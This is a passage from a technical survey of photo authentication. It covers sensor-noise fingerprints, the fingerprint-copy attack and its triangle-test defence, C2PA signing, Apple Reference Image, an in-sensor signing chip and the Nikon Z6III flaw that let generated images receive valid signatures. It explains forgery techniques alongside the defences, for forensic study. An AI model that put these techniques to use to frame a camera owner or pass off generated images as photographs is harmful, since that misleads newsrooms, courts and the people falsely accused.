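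Nebioglu and colleagues expect fingerprint methods to fail when a tool restores the original pixels outside the edit, because the background then looks genuine. They are right about a single score over the whole picture, but a region test with the correct camera's fingerprint has a better chance, since an intact background makes the hole in the pattern easier to see. An edit covering 4% of a 12-megapixel original is as large as a square of nearly 700 pixels a side, which the test should find easily unless the phone has already removed most of the pattern. The test is less likely to find the same edit in a 100,000-pixel copy from a website, where it is only 63 pixels wide.

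## Copying a camera's pattern into another picture

A match shows that a camera recorded a picture only if nobody could have copied the sensor's pattern into it. But anyone with enough pictures from the camera can compute its fingerprint, as an examiner does, and add it to another picture. Each picture the owner publishes reveals a little more of the fingerprint.

### Framing a camera's owner

*Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, by Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, describes how Eve could frame Alice for a picture taken with a different camera. Eve collects pictures that Alice has posted online, estimates the fingerprint of Alice's camera from them, and adds a faint copy of it to the other picture. The examiner's test then attributes that picture to Alice. This forgery became known as the fingerprint-copy attack, and the same three researchers published a journal article on it in 2011. Kirchner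 traces the idea to the 2006 paper on nine cameras, so it is about as old as the method.

Eve can start with any picture, whatever it shows and wherever it came from. Geradts includes images that no camera took among the possible starting points, so a generated image can acquire a real sensor's pattern this way. The generic noise that Nebioglu and colleagues added would not give an image such a pattern.

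In the worked example, a genuine picture of a million pixels has an expected PCE of about 38,000. Suppose that Eve estimates the fingerprint from 20 of Alice's pictures and that her copy is as strong as the real pattern. Errors in her estimate add a little noise, but the forgery's expected PCE is still about 36,700. The score can't separate the two, so a match has a likelihood ratio of about 1 when the alternative is a good copy. Even if only one in 1,000 of the pictures that a phone did not take carried its copied fingerprint, the Flickr ratio of 41,000 would fall to about 950.

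Eve can still make mistakes unrelated to the fingerprint. A JPEG file contains the step sizes used to compress it, and Goljan and colleagues note that Alice can object if her camera never uses those steps. She can also object if the file shows signs of being compressed twice, or if its missing colours were estimated by a method her camera does not use. In their experiments, the researchers assumed that Eve avoids all these mistakes.

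### The trace of the stolen pictures

Alice's best defence comes from the error in Eve's estimate, which includes random noise and bits of the scene from each stolen picture. Suppose one of the 20 stolen pictures shows a fence. Some of the fence's edges remain in that picture's residual, and averaging 20 residuals leaves them at a twentieth of their strength. Eve plants these faint edges along with the rest of her estimate. A picture that Alice really took of her cat shares the sensor's pattern with the fence picture, but it doesn't contain the faint edges of the fence.

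The worked example shows the size of the effect. In the fence picture's residual, the sensor's pattern has a variance of 1 and the other noise has a variance of 25. The cat picture shares only the pattern, so the expected correlation between the two residuals is 1/26, or about 0.038. The forgery shares the pattern and a twentieth of the other noise:

$$\rho = \frac{1 + 25/20}{\sqrt{26 \times 27.25}} \approx 0.085$$

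The numbers under the root are the total variances of the fence picture's residual and the forgery's residual, and the forgery's variance includes Eve's error. The difference between 0.085 and 0.038 is far above the chance level of about 0.001, so it is easy to detect.

Alice can call a correlation of 0.085 too high only if she knows what value to expect. She takes new pictures that Eve can't have used, computes her own fingerprint from them, and correlates it with the fence picture and with the suspicious one. These correlations are about 0.196 and 0.192. If the two pictures share only the sensor's pattern, the correlation between them should be the product of these values, 0.038. The three correlations form the sides of a triangle, so Goljan and colleagues call this the triangle test. With real pictures, Alice also has to correct for brightness and texture. To learn how far off the prediction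 usually is, she tests it on other pictures that Eve never had.

The more pictures Eve uses, the less each one contributes, and the harder it is to recognise:

| Pictures Eve used | Predicted correlation | Expected correlation with the forgery | Excess, in multiples of the chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 47 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 10 |
| 300 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.039 | 1 |

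With 1,000 pictures, the excess in any one of them is no larger than chance. But Alice can add up all 1,000 excesses. Random deviations partly cancel, while the excesses all have the same sign, so their sum would be about 30 times what chance typically produces.

### How the test does with real cameras

Goljan and colleagues disguised six Flickr pictures from a Canon A520 as pictures from a Canon G2 and set the test to flag one innocent picture in 1,000. They also considered a case in which Alice has several forgeries but none of the stolen pictures. Eve planted the same estimate of the camera's pattern, with the same error, in every forgery, so Alice can run the triangle test on two forgeries at a time.

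| Pictures Eve used | Stolen pictures recognised | Other forgeries recognised from one forgery |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 82–99% |
| 50 | 60–100% | 63–95% |
| 100 | 20–76% | 40–85% |

The lowest figure in every range below 100% comes from the same picture. More than a quarter of that picture is overexposed sky, which makes the prediction less accurate.

Recognising even 20% of the stolen pictures is a good result for Alice. If she tests 100 stolen pictures and 20 raise the alarm, chance alone would produce only about 0.1 alarms on average. Pooling the pictures makes fuller use of this evidence. In one trial, Eve had used 100 pictures, and Alice tested 40 drawn at random from a set in which half were stolen. The pooled test detected the forgery in 99% of repetitions, whereas the test on single pictures recognised only 48% of the stolen ones.

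*An Improved Statistic for the Pooled Triangle Test against PRNU-Copy Attack* (Barni, Santoyo García and Tondi, 2018) makes the pooled test work better on large collections. The original test treated unusually low correlations, as well as high ones, as evidence of forgery, although a stolen picture should only raise the correlation. The new version treats low correlations as evidence against forgery. When Eve used all 1,000 pictures Alice had published, it detected 95% of small forgeries at a false positive rate of 3%, while the original detected 8%. These rates, measured with one pair of Nikon models, give a positive result from the new test a likelihood ratio of about 32.

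*Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2017) reports an improved way of copying that still fools camera identification and makes the triangle test much less reliable. Barni and colleagues found that evasions published before their paper lose most of their effect once Alice pools her pictures. Pooling works best when Alice can test every picture Eve might have had, which Kirchner points out may mean every picture Alice ever made public.

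A forged photograph can also keep traces of the camera that took it. Bruno and colleagues filtered the pictures from their 20 Nikons, then planted the patterns of the other cameras in them. More than 90% of the forgeries matched the planted camera best, but the second-best match was almost always the true camera. Copying between four different phone models worked in only 5% of cases, probably because cropping or resizing the pattern to fit another sensor misaligned it. (Their table gives 28.6%, apparently because it includes pictures given back their own phone's pattern.) An examiner who has a candidate for the true camera can use this trace, but it doesn't help with a generated image, which no camera took.

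### A test on simulated sensors

In November 2026, Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, published new measurements of both the attack and the defence. In each of 100 trials he simulated two cameras with 128-by-128-pixel sensors. He estimated one camera's fingerprint from ten of its pictures and added it to a picture from the other, just strongly enough to reach a PCE of 60, the customary threshold. The average forgery differed from its original by about 0.3 grey levels at a typical pixel, too little for anyone to see. An examiner who relied on that threshold would have attributed all 100 forgeries to the wrong camera.

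His version of the triangle test needs no fresh fingerprint. For every pair of the victim's pictures, it multiplies the three correlations among that pair and the questioned picture, then keeps the highest product. To judge whether that product is unusual, he also calculated the highest product for each of 20 pictures from unrelated cameras, and expressed each result as a number of typical deviations above the median of those 20.

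The test separated forged from innocent pictures with an AUC of 0.999. With the cut-off at 6.9 deviations, it caught every forgery and wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent pictures. In the trials, 13% of the innocent pictures exceeded a cut-off of 3, although only about one in 740 would do so if the scores followed a bell curve. One innocent picture scored 16.1, higher than the weakest forgery at 8.8. Geradts concludes that examiners must set the cut-off from a cohort and not from a formula, since a false finding of forgery does as much damage as a missed one.

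The experiment did not test genuine pictures from the victim's camera, which is the comparison that matters most in casework. The innocent pictures and the cohort all came from other cameras, so they would not match the victim's fingerprint or be suspected of carrying a copy of it. An examiner needs the triangle test after a match, to tell a copy from a picture that the camera really took. A real picture shares the sensor's pattern with every other picture from that camera, including the stolen ones. In the worked example, with 20 stolen pictures, a genuine picture would score hundreds of times higher than one from an unrelated camera, so a cut-off based on unrelated cameras would flag it as a forgery. The copy would score about five times higher than the genuine picture, so the test could probably separate the two if the cohort consisted of genuine pictures from the victim's camera. The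 version by Goljan and colleagues avoids the problem because its prediction already allows for the shared pattern.

Even if a properly calibrated test kept the same error rates, most of the pictures it flagged could be genuine. Suppose that one in 100 pictures matching a camera has a copied pattern, and that the test catches all of these. If it also flags 5% of genuine pictures, a flagged picture has a 17% chance of having a copied pattern. If it flags 13%, the chance is 7%.

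The simulation also leaves out much of what makes real cases hard. A 12-megapixel picture has more than 700 times as many pixels as the simulated sensors, and the simulated pattern varied by 3% from pixel to pixel, compared with 0.55% in the Canon G2. The simulation did not include estimation of missing colours, JPEG compression or phone software that merges frames or leaves shared patterns. Eve used only ten pictures, and the examiner had exactly those ten, which is close to the easiest case for the defence. Geradts presents the experiment as showing that the score can be fooled and that the triangle test can recover the forgery.

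### Copying with neural networks

The triangle test depends on Eve averaging particular pictures and adding the result to another picture. A neural network could instead learn what a camera's pictures have in common, without carrying over recognisable traces of any one of them. Geradts expects this to weaken the link that the test measures.

In the best-known example, *SpoC*, Cozzolino, Thies and colleagues (2019) trained a network to alter generated images until they had the traces of a chosen camera model. The network needed sample pictures from that model but no knowledge of the detectors it was meant to fool. Four programs that identify which of ten camera models took a picture attributed between 56% and 73% of the altered images to the intended model, where guessing would give 10%. Before the alteration, five detectors of machine generation caught between 22% and 82% of images from two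 generators that the network had not been trained on. Afterwards, none caught more than about 5%. The typical change was about seven grey levels, far larger than in Geradts's forgeries, though the researchers saw no clear visible flaws.

These results do not show that SpoC can defeat a sensor fingerprint. SpoC copies the traces of a camera model, which come mostly from processing, whereas PRNU is a pattern of values across the pixels of one sensor. The network learned from small patches taken at random positions, so it could not learn which value belongs at each pixel. Cozzolino and colleagues did not test their images against the fingerprint of an individual camera, and there is little reason to expect a match.

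SpoC is a more direct threat to the camera-model networks that help examiners find small altered regions. *Attacking Image Splicing Detection and Localization Algorithms Using Synthetic Traces* (2022) trains a network to give an altered picture consistent traces throughout, so that a pasted region no longer stands out. *Neural noiseprint transfer* (Elliethy, 2023) moves a learned camera trace from an authentic picture to a forged one. Geradts also cites work from 2025 that transfers the sensor's own pattern into generated images. He thinks the most valuable next step is a detector for learned copying that an examiner could explain in court.

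### Keeping part of the fingerprint private

*On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* (Quiring, Kirchner and Rieck, 2019) describes a defence that Alice can prepare before anyone forges a picture. It relies on JPEG compression discarding fine detail. If Alice publishes only JPEGs and keeps her uncompressed pictures private, Eve can estimate only the coarse part of the fingerprint. The examiner then tests any uncompressed picture attributed to Alice's camera for the fine part alone.

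Using only the 28 finest of JPEG's 64 components, Quiring and colleagues recognised uncompressed pictures from six Nikon cameras as reliably as with the full fingerprint. They then tested an attacker who had 4,648 public pictures from another Nikon. When those pictures had a JPEG quality of 85, the copied fingerprint did not match in the 15 finest components, however strongly the attacker applied it. The attacker also failed to reconstruct the missing detail from what remained.

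At quality 90, a very strong copy could still pass when the examiner used all 28 components. But a stronger copy also carries more noise from the stolen pictures. In a test with 150 stolen pictures, the triangle test already recognised more than half of them at the strength where Eve's copy began to pass. Together, the two defences make it hard for Eve to avoid detection.

The protection fails if Alice has published pictures of very high JPEG quality, and the forgery succeeded at quality 100. Quiring and colleagues collected 1.4 million pictures from five websites and found an average quality of 83.5 with a standard deviation of 9.2. If those values follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the pictures were above 90. The test also works only on an uncompressed picture, because a genuine JPEG has lost the fine part as well. All the cameras tested were Nikons with interchangeable lenses, whereas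 a phone's noise reduction may remove the fine part before the owner sees the picture.

Requesting the raw file is therefore useful because it prevents Eve from using compression to hide the forgery and lets the examiner test the whole pattern.

### When the owner is the forger

These defences protect an innocent owner against somebody else. A newsroom often has to deal instead with a sender who may want to pass off a generated image as a photograph from his own camera. He has the camera and its full-quality files, so he can estimate the fine part of the fingerprint too. He can do this from pictures he never shares, which leaves the newsroom no stolen pictures for the triangle test. If he lends the editor his camera, its fingerprint will match the image. A raw file is weaker evidence here than it was for Alice, because it helped her mainly by containing information the forger lacked.

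The newsroom can still compare the sender's submissions with each other, since two pictures with the same planted estimate of the camera's pattern share its errors. In the experiments by Goljan and colleagues, this comparison recognised between 40% and 85% of the other forgeries when the estimate came from 100 pictures. It needs at least two forgeries, so it doesn't work when a sender submits only one fake among genuine photographs.

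An examiner can also look for the generator's own fingerprint, because planting a camera's pattern adds to a picture's noise without necessarily removing what was there. Klier and Baier could still detect the generator's fingerprint after cropping, but their experiment did not include images with planted patterns.

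## How cameras sign pictures at capture

Every picture Alice publishes reveals a little of her sensor's fingerprint, but a digital signature depends on a secret number that never appears in a picture. Eve can therefore collect thousands of Alice's signed pictures and still be unable to sign one as Alice.

### Hashes, keys, certificates and timestamps

A camera that signs a picture first computes its hash, a short number that a fixed public procedure derives from the whole file. SHA-256, a widely used procedure, always produces 256 bits, whatever the file's size. Changing one pixel by one grey level gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second picture with the same hash.

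The camera then combines the hash with its private key, the secret number, and the result is the signature. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. RSA, an older signing method still in wide use, shows the principle with small numbers. Suppose that the public key consists of 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash is 4. The camera raises the hash to the seventh power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

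$$4^7 = 16{,}384 = 496 \times 33 + 16$$

The signature is 16. The viewer cubes it to get 4,096, then divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. This equals the hash that she computes from the picture herself, so the signature is valid. If somebody had altered the picture and its hash were now 5, the check would fail. A forger could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. In the version of RSA that Apple uses, the number in place of 33 has 925 digits, and nobody knows how to factor one that long.

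A valid signature doesn't show whose key made it. A forger can create his own pair of keys and sign a generated image, and the signature will pass the check. The viewer therefore also needs a certificate, a statement signed by an authority confirming that a public key belongs to, say, a Nikon camera. Her software has a trust list of authorities that it accepts, and it warns her if a certificate doesn't lead back to one of them. C2PA (2025) uses X.509, the certificate format that websites also use.

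Certificates expire and keys get stolen, so a viewer may need to know when a file was signed. A timestamping service can sign the hash together with the current time, which proves that the file existed by then. To prove that a file did not exist before a certain time, the camera includes something recent and unpredictable in the data it signs, much as a kidnapper photographs a hostage with that day's newspaper.

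### A C2PA manifest from shutter to viewer

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification (C2PA, 2026) describes how a camera packages all this. It was published in January, and version 2.4 has since followed. When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera produces a JPEG. A component called the claim generator then writes assertions, which are individual statements about the file. The specification's example has three: details of the camera with its GPS position, a thumbnail, and a hash of the picture. The generator lists the assertions in a "claim" (unrelated to the five claims about a picture) and signs it. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which the camera writes into the JPEG.

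The viewer's software, called a validator, checks the signature on the claim and whether C2PA's trust list includes the authority that issued the certificate. It checks any timestamp against a separate list of timestamping services. It then compares each assertion with the claim and recomputes the picture's hash, so it can detect a changed GPS position from the mismatched assertion and a changed pixel from the mismatched hash. C2PA calls the hash's link between manifest and pixels a hard binding.

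A valid manifest shows that the holder of a particular key signed these statements about exactly these pixels, but not that the statements are true. A signed GPS position, for example, is only as reliable as the receiver that supplied it. The signer may not have made some or all of the statements, since the C2PA specification distinguishes assertions the signer created from those it gathered while assembling the manifest. Under C2PA's guiding principles, its specifications should let people check that nobody has tampered with provenance data, without rating the data as good or bad.

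A valid manifest does not mean that a camera was involved. Image generators also use the Content Credentials format to record that they made a picture, so a viewer has to read the manifest's contents as well as check its signature. C2PA reported in February 2026 that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials.

### Signing the finished picture

A signature protects a picture only after it is signed, so the main design question is where in the camera to sign. Leica, Sony, Nikon and Google all sign the finished picture, so the signed file is the one people look at. According to PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026), the main processor does the signing in a C2PA camera, and it is usually a separate chip from the sensor.

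The camera signs whatever reaches the processor, whether or not the sensor recorded it. According to Apple, an attacker could feed false pixels into the connection from the sensor, or take over the operating system and alter the picture before the camera signs it. *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation* (Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues, 2026) describes false input as relatively easy to inject when the sensor and the signing hardware are separate, because the data cross exposed wiring. In such a camera, the assumption that it signs only what its sensor recorded depends on the security of the wiring and of all the software between the sensor and the key.

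Availability varies widely by maker. Sony has offered signing on several Alpha cameras, mainly to news organisations, which need a licence for it. Nikon added it to the Z6III in August 2025 but suspended the service within weeks because of a flaw. Google made signing the default on the Pixel 10.

C2PA's conformance programme gives signing products an assurance level based on how well they protect the key and the software that uses it. Lynch and Hanna reported that the Pixel 10's camera app had reached Level 2, the highest level defined at the time. The level measures the device's security, not the content of its pictures. A Level 2 phone signs a garbled 100x zoom picture as securely as an ordinary one, and only the label distinguishes them.

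The claim that no generative step was used to make a picture rests on the camera's own description of what it did. That description is useful if the phone's software records its processing accurately, but it can't be trusted at all if somebody has compromised the phone.

*Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes a way to protect image data from the sensor until it is signed, while still producing a finished picture. The phone encrypts and authenticates the data on its way to a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the processor that the operating system can neither read nor change. Software in this area converts the raw data to a JPEG, writes the C2PA manifest and signs it. The operating system receives the picture only afterwards, so malicious apps can't alter it before it is signed.

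Converting sensor data into a picture inside the protected area works well if the conversion is simple. But a current phone merges frames, imitates lens blur and runs several neural networks. Moving all of that into the protected area would put a large amount of complicated code next to the signing key, and skipping those steps would produce a plainer picture than buyers expect.

### Signing raw pixels in an iPhone

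A sensor that signs its own raw values avoids the exposed wiring and the operating system. But developing those values into a viewable photograph changes them, so the sensor's signature no longer matches, and another party has to confirm that the photograph came from the signed data. In September 2026, Apple introduced Apple Reference Image, a system in which its own servers make this check (Apple, 2026).

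Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, draws on long experience with the human rights organisation WITNESS and a pre-launch briefing by Apple. He explains that each sensor generates its own pair of keys when it first starts up on the production line and never releases the private key. Apple certifies the public key. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, add that the Secure Enclave, the iPhone's security chip, has its own key, and that Apple signs a record of which sensor belongs with which chip. A sensor moved to other hardware should fail this check.

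The owner has to turn the feature on and choose Reference mode in the camera app. The sensor then restarts into a state in which its firmware can't modify the pixels. It doesn't fill in colours, adjust tones or compress anything, and it signs the values immediately after capture. The Secure Enclave signs the few details that come from outside the sensor, such as the zoom setting. Husain and Nguyen write the two signatures as

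$$\sigma_S = \text{Sign}_{\text{sensor}}(R \parallel h)$$

$$\sigma_E = \text{Sign}_{\text{enclave}}(H(\sigma_S) \parallel M)$$

where $R$ is the raw picture, $h$ is a hash of timestamp and device records, $M$ is the outside information, $H$ is a hash function and $\parallel$ means joining two pieces of data. Since the Secure Enclave signs a hash of the sensor's signature, nobody can take the zoom setting from one picture and attach it to another.

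Apple uses signed time tokens instead of the phone's clock, which the owner can change. The phone fetches a token from Apple every 15 minutes on average, and the sensor includes the latest one in what it signs. After the capture, the phone requests a second timestamp. If the latest token is from 14:00 and the second timestamp is from 14:08, the photographer took the picture within that window. If the phone was offline from Monday to Thursday, the window covers all those days. If the servers can't verify the first token, Apple uses 31 March 2026 as the earliest date, because the feature did not exist before then. Software that controlled the phone could widen the window by delaying requests, but it couldn't make the window exclude the true time.

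The signed package, called the "digital negative", stays on the phone beside the ordinary, editable photo. The owner can keep it indefinitely or share it undeveloped.

### Developing the negative on Apple's servers

When the owner wants a picture to show people, the phone uploads the whole negative to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for processing users' data without letting its staff see them. The servers check both signatures, the pairing of sensor and security chip, and the timestamps. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), they also confirm that Apple has approved the software handling the image. A neural network then scores how well the raw data fit the physical behaviour of Apple's sensors, as a backup in case somebody gets past the signatures.

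The servers only then fill in the missing colours, adjust the tones and compress the result to a JPEG. The picture skips the elaborate processing of a normal iPhone photo, so it will probably look duller, but it is better evidence because none of these steps requires a generative model. Apple's signing service signs the JPEG with both RSA and ML-DSA, a newer method designed to resist quantum computers, so a forger would have to break both.

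Apple then moves the negative to the phone's deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner recovers it. Once it is erased, nobody can repeat the checks, and a sceptic has only Apple's signature to rely on. A photographer who expects a dispute should keep the negative.

How far that signature can be trusted depends on the server software. Apple says experts can examine the software to verify that developing doesn't alter the picture, and it records every production version in a public log that it can't secretly rewrite. Such an examination is harder because outsiders can't rebuild the running programs from the published source code, according to an analysis of the servers that Husain and Nguyen cite, and because Apple sometimes publishes the programs up to 90 days late. Apple also keeps the scoring network secret, which Gregory finds defensible because publishing it would help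 attackers evade it.

The iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max went on sale on 18 September 2026. Only their main cameras can take reference images. At launch the feature was unavailable in China, and people in the European Union could develop and view reference images but not take them. Viewing reference images requires a device running one of Apple's 2026 operating systems.

### Hiding the photographer

Apple objects to C2PA partly because a signature may tie a picture to a particular device or person, which is dangerous for someone photographing a police crackdown, for example. Every reference image has the same Apple signature, so the signature can't show that two pictures came from one phone. The phone also requests its timestamps through a relay that hides its internet address from the timestamping service. Google solved the same problem within C2PA by having the Pixel 10 sign each picture with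 a different certificate, as Lynch and Hanna explain, so camera makers can avoid the exposure that Apple criticises and still follow the standard.

Apple's stated requirement goes beyond unlinkable signatures: an outside observer must not be able to tell whether any two reference images came from the same device. The sensor's noise pattern could still link them unless the servers remove it while developing the picture. In the earlier worked example, two million-pixel pictures from one sensor had an expected PCE of about 1,500 when compared directly, and a reference image skips most of the phone processing that normally weakens the pattern. Comparing reference images from a few phones would show whether they can be linked this way.

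Apple learns more than the public does. Husain and Nguyen quote its privacy notice, which says the servers send Apple sensor identifiers and some of the photo's metadata, but not the raw picture. Apple may keep photo IDs or device information even after the owner turns the feature off. It can hardly avoid keeping some record of this kind, because it wants to be able to revoke all pictures from a compromised sensor. The photographer is therefore anonymous to viewers, but not necessarily to Apple or to an authority that can compel Apple to hand over its records. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this dependence on Apple's cloud soon after the announcement.

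The servers must also decrypt the raw picture to develop it. A phone checks that a server runs an approved program before sending anything, but the check only identifies the program. Husain and Nguyen tested what it could miss by building a small imitation of the system with two approved programs. One converted photographs and kept nothing. The other converted them and secretly saved a gradient, the set of adjustments that a training step would make to a neural network. Both passed every check on 27 photographs and returned identical JPEGs.

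The gradient amounted to a copy of the picture. In the simplest kind of network layer, the adjustment to each weight is one pixel value multiplied by a common factor, and the adjustment to another parameter, the bias, is that factor. Dividing one by the other gives back the input:

$$x = \frac{\nabla_{W}}{\nabla_{b}}$$

Husain and Nguyen recovered every photograph almost perfectly at 64 by 64 pixels, from about 48 kilobytes of saved data each. They do not claim that Apple does anything like this, and the experiment did not run on Apple's servers. For the leak to happen, Apple would have to approve a leaking program and outside experts would have to overlook it. Authenticity also depends on these checks, because a faulty developing program on the approved list would produce pictures with valid signatures.

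### A chip that signs its own measurements

Cardes and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, built a sensor, a hashing unit and a signing unit into a single chip, so an attacker would have to tamper with the silicon itself to feed it false data. The prototype, which they described in March 2026, records the voltages of heart cells, not images. Its data arrive at a million bits per second, far less than an image sensor produces.

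The chip divides the recording into blocks of about ten seconds and computes a hash for each:

$$h_n = \text{SHA-256}(\text{data}_n,\ h_{n-1},\ \text{flag}_n)$$

The flag marks whether a block is the first after a restart. Each hash includes the one before it, so removing or reordering blocks breaks the chain. For the first block, the chip uses a recent hash from a public blockchain, an online register whose past entries nobody can change. This shows that the block is newer than that hash. Software then publishes the signed hashes on the same blockchain. From these entries, the researchers could show that they recorded a sample of heart cells on 6 August 2021 between 14:34 and 14:40.

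Anyone with the recording, the chip's public key and the register can repeat the check without using the manufacturer's servers. They still have to trust that nobody can read the private key, that the manufacturer published the right public key, and that the register is permanent. The prototype does not meet the first condition, so the word "foolproof" in the title of PetaPixel's article describes the plan better than the chip. The prototype cannot generate a key on the chip, so its designers know the private keys and could sign manipulated data. They acknowledge this and recommend that real products generate keys on the chip, as Apple's sensors do.

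Cardes and colleagues calculate that a modern chip could sign 60 blocks a second at the data rates of live video. Many camera sensors have two or more stacked layers of silicon, and in these the signing unit should be on the layer that turns voltages into numbers. An attacker could in theory still inject false voltages between the layers, but would need a cleanroom and thousands of microscopic connections.

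IOB, the Basel institute that helped develop the chip, writes in *As deepfakes rise, a chip could bring back trust* (2026) that authenticity no longer depends on trusting software. That holds for raw data, but software still has to convert the data into a finished photograph. Husain and Nguyen discuss several ways to do this without relying on one company's servers. An open program that always gives the same output for the same raw file would let anyone repeat the conversion, but the photographer would have to share the raw file. A zero-knowledge proof could show cryptographically that a JPEG came from a signed raw file without revealing that file, but producing such proofs for image processing still takes a great deal of computation.

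### What each design supports

| Design | Claims it supports | What the viewer has to trust | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished picture signed by the main processor (Sony, Nikon, Pixel) | *Some sensor* and *unchanged*; *no generative step* only by the camera's own label | Key storage, wiring, the camera's software, C2PA's trust list | Selected Sony cameras; Nikon suspended its service; default on the Pixel 10 |
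| Protected route to an isolated area (*Signing Right Away*) | The same, even if the operating system is compromised | The sensor connection and the code in the isolated area | A research proposal |
| Apple Reference Image | *Some sensor*, *unchanged* and *no generative step* | Apple's factory records, server software and signing service | Main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro models, with regional limits |
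| ETH Zurich chip | *This sensor*, *some sensor*, *unchanged* and *no generative step*, for raw data only | The key on the chip, the published public key, the public register | A laboratory prototype that is not a camera |

None of the designs establishes that a picture shows a real scene, because a camera signs a picture of a screen in the same way as a picture of a street.

*This sensor* is missing from Apple's row because of the privacy protection. The ETH chip has one public key, which openly links all its recordings to it, while a viewer of a reference image can learn only that some iPhone took it. To identify the iPhone, an investigator would have to get the answer from Apple, or obtain the phone and compare its sensor fingerprint with the picture. The reference image should suit that comparison better than an ordinary iPhone photo, if the servers left the fingerprint in.

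## Valid signatures on pictures that do not show a real scene

The case for signatures assumes that the camera signs only what its sensor recorded, and that the sensor recorded the scene itself rather than a picture of it. Cryptography does not guarantee either assumption, and if one fails, validators still report a valid signature. The first assumption has already failed in a camera that was on sale.

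### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware 2.00 for the Z6III, a mirrorless camera. The update made the camera the first Nikon product to support C2PA signing. Nikon released the function as a public beta and offered it mainly to media organisations and to creators whose work has to be trusted.

About a week later, photographer Adam Horshack found that his Z6III would sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* traces the fault to the Multiple Exposure mode, which blends several frames into one picture. One of those frames can be a raw file already on the memory card. The camera did not check where that file came from, and it signed the blend as its own capture. Horshack photographed a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" with a second Z6III on which he had not set up signing, and the first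 camera signed the result. The verification website of the Content Authenticity Initiative, the industry group behind Content Credentials, accepted the picture.

The weakness was an ordinary photographic feature that could bring in pixels from outside, which Horshack called one of the "soft targets" of a signing system. He had not broken any cryptography. The private key stayed in the camera, and the signature was mathematically correct.

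The first picture was a photograph, although a different camera had taken it. Later in September, Horshack got his camera to sign a generated image of a pug in an airliner's cockpit. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, the signed image was an exact digital copy of the generated file, not a photograph of a screen. The signed file presented the pug as a Z6III photograph, so *this sensor*, *some sensor*, *no generative step* and *real scene* were all false. Only *unchanged* was true, and only in the sense that nobody had altered the file after the camera signed it.

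PetaPixel suggests fixing the flaw by making the camera either refuse unsigned files in Multiple Exposure mode or leave blended pictures unsigned. Leaving them unsigned is simpler, and photographers would lose little. A camera that accepted only signed files could still blend two genuine photographs into a scene that never existed, so the manifest would have to record that the picture is a blend.

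After repairing this mode, a maker still has to find every other feature that lets pixels reach the signing step without coming from the sensor. heise's *Photo news*, a column on a German technology site, proposes that companies in the initiative test each other's firmware before release, even if that delays a product. Outside testers would probably help, since a maker's own staff know how each feature is meant to be used and may overlook other uses. The column also suggests that Nikon's mistake led to few fake photographs, because hardly anyone uses the system yet.

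### Suspension and revocation

PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported that Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service the next day. The suspension kept new users from installing certificates. Cameras that already had one kept signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service, which then removed the certificate, so a forger had a reason not to connect.

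Later that month, Nikon told its users by email that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued since the launch. The credentials on their existing pictures could no longer prove provenance. This was the right decision, but it also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong. The fault had existed since the launch, so no earlier signatures were safe.

Even then, common validators kept accepting the signatures. C2PA's software kit for developers includes code to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, but the available tools did not run that check by default. When Horshack made the tools run it, his false pictures failed validation. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to run the check by default. Nikon could not make that change itself because other people maintain the tools.

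The heise columnist suspects that C2PA had no plan for a worldwide recall of certificates. The unused code suggests that its developers had considered one and left it switched off. They may have had practical reasons. To check for revocation, a validator needs fresh information from the issuer, so it can't run the check offline, and the request could tell the issuer that somebody is examining a picture from a particular camera. A validator that skips the check could at least report that the signature is valid and that the certificate's revocation status is unknown, instead of reporting only "valid".

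The Nikon case also shows that a signature can lose value as evidence without changing. Suppose honest Z6III owners always sign their pictures, and only one forger in 10,000 could obtain a false Nikon signature in August. A valid signature then had a likelihood ratio of 10,000. If press coverage raised the share of capable forgers to one in ten, the ratio fell to 10 for anyone whose validator ignored revocation.

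Nikon promised to announce on its cloud website when the service returns. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reported that the company had given no timetable for a fix. It is unconfirmed whether the service has resumed.

### Why a protected key is not enough

Nobody had taken control of Horshack's camera, but malicious software, or an owner who wants to forge pictures, may take over a phone's operating system. Phone makers keep signing keys in protected hardware that never releases them, so a thief cannot copy the key to another computer. But the hardware still has to use the key when the phone requests a signature, so a compromised operating system can request signatures for forged pictures.

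The signing hardware also cannot detect a bad request, because it typically receives only a hash, and the hash of a photograph looks as random as the hash of a generated image. Before the hash is computed, software chooses which pixels to include. An attacker who controls that software can get a valid signature on a generated image without stealing the key, which is Apple's objection to signing at the end of processing.

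One defence is to be careful about which phones get certificates. Google, which issues them for its Pixel phones, points out that issuers have an incentive to supply only genuine copies of apps from trusted developers. But this check applies only at the time a certificate is issued. Google designed Pixels to sign pictures offline, so they have to store certificates in advance, and an attacker might take over a phone before it uses them. Certificates that expire quickly would shorten this gap, but they would also leave photographers unable to sign pictures after a few days without a network, which is common for people documenting a war or a disaster.

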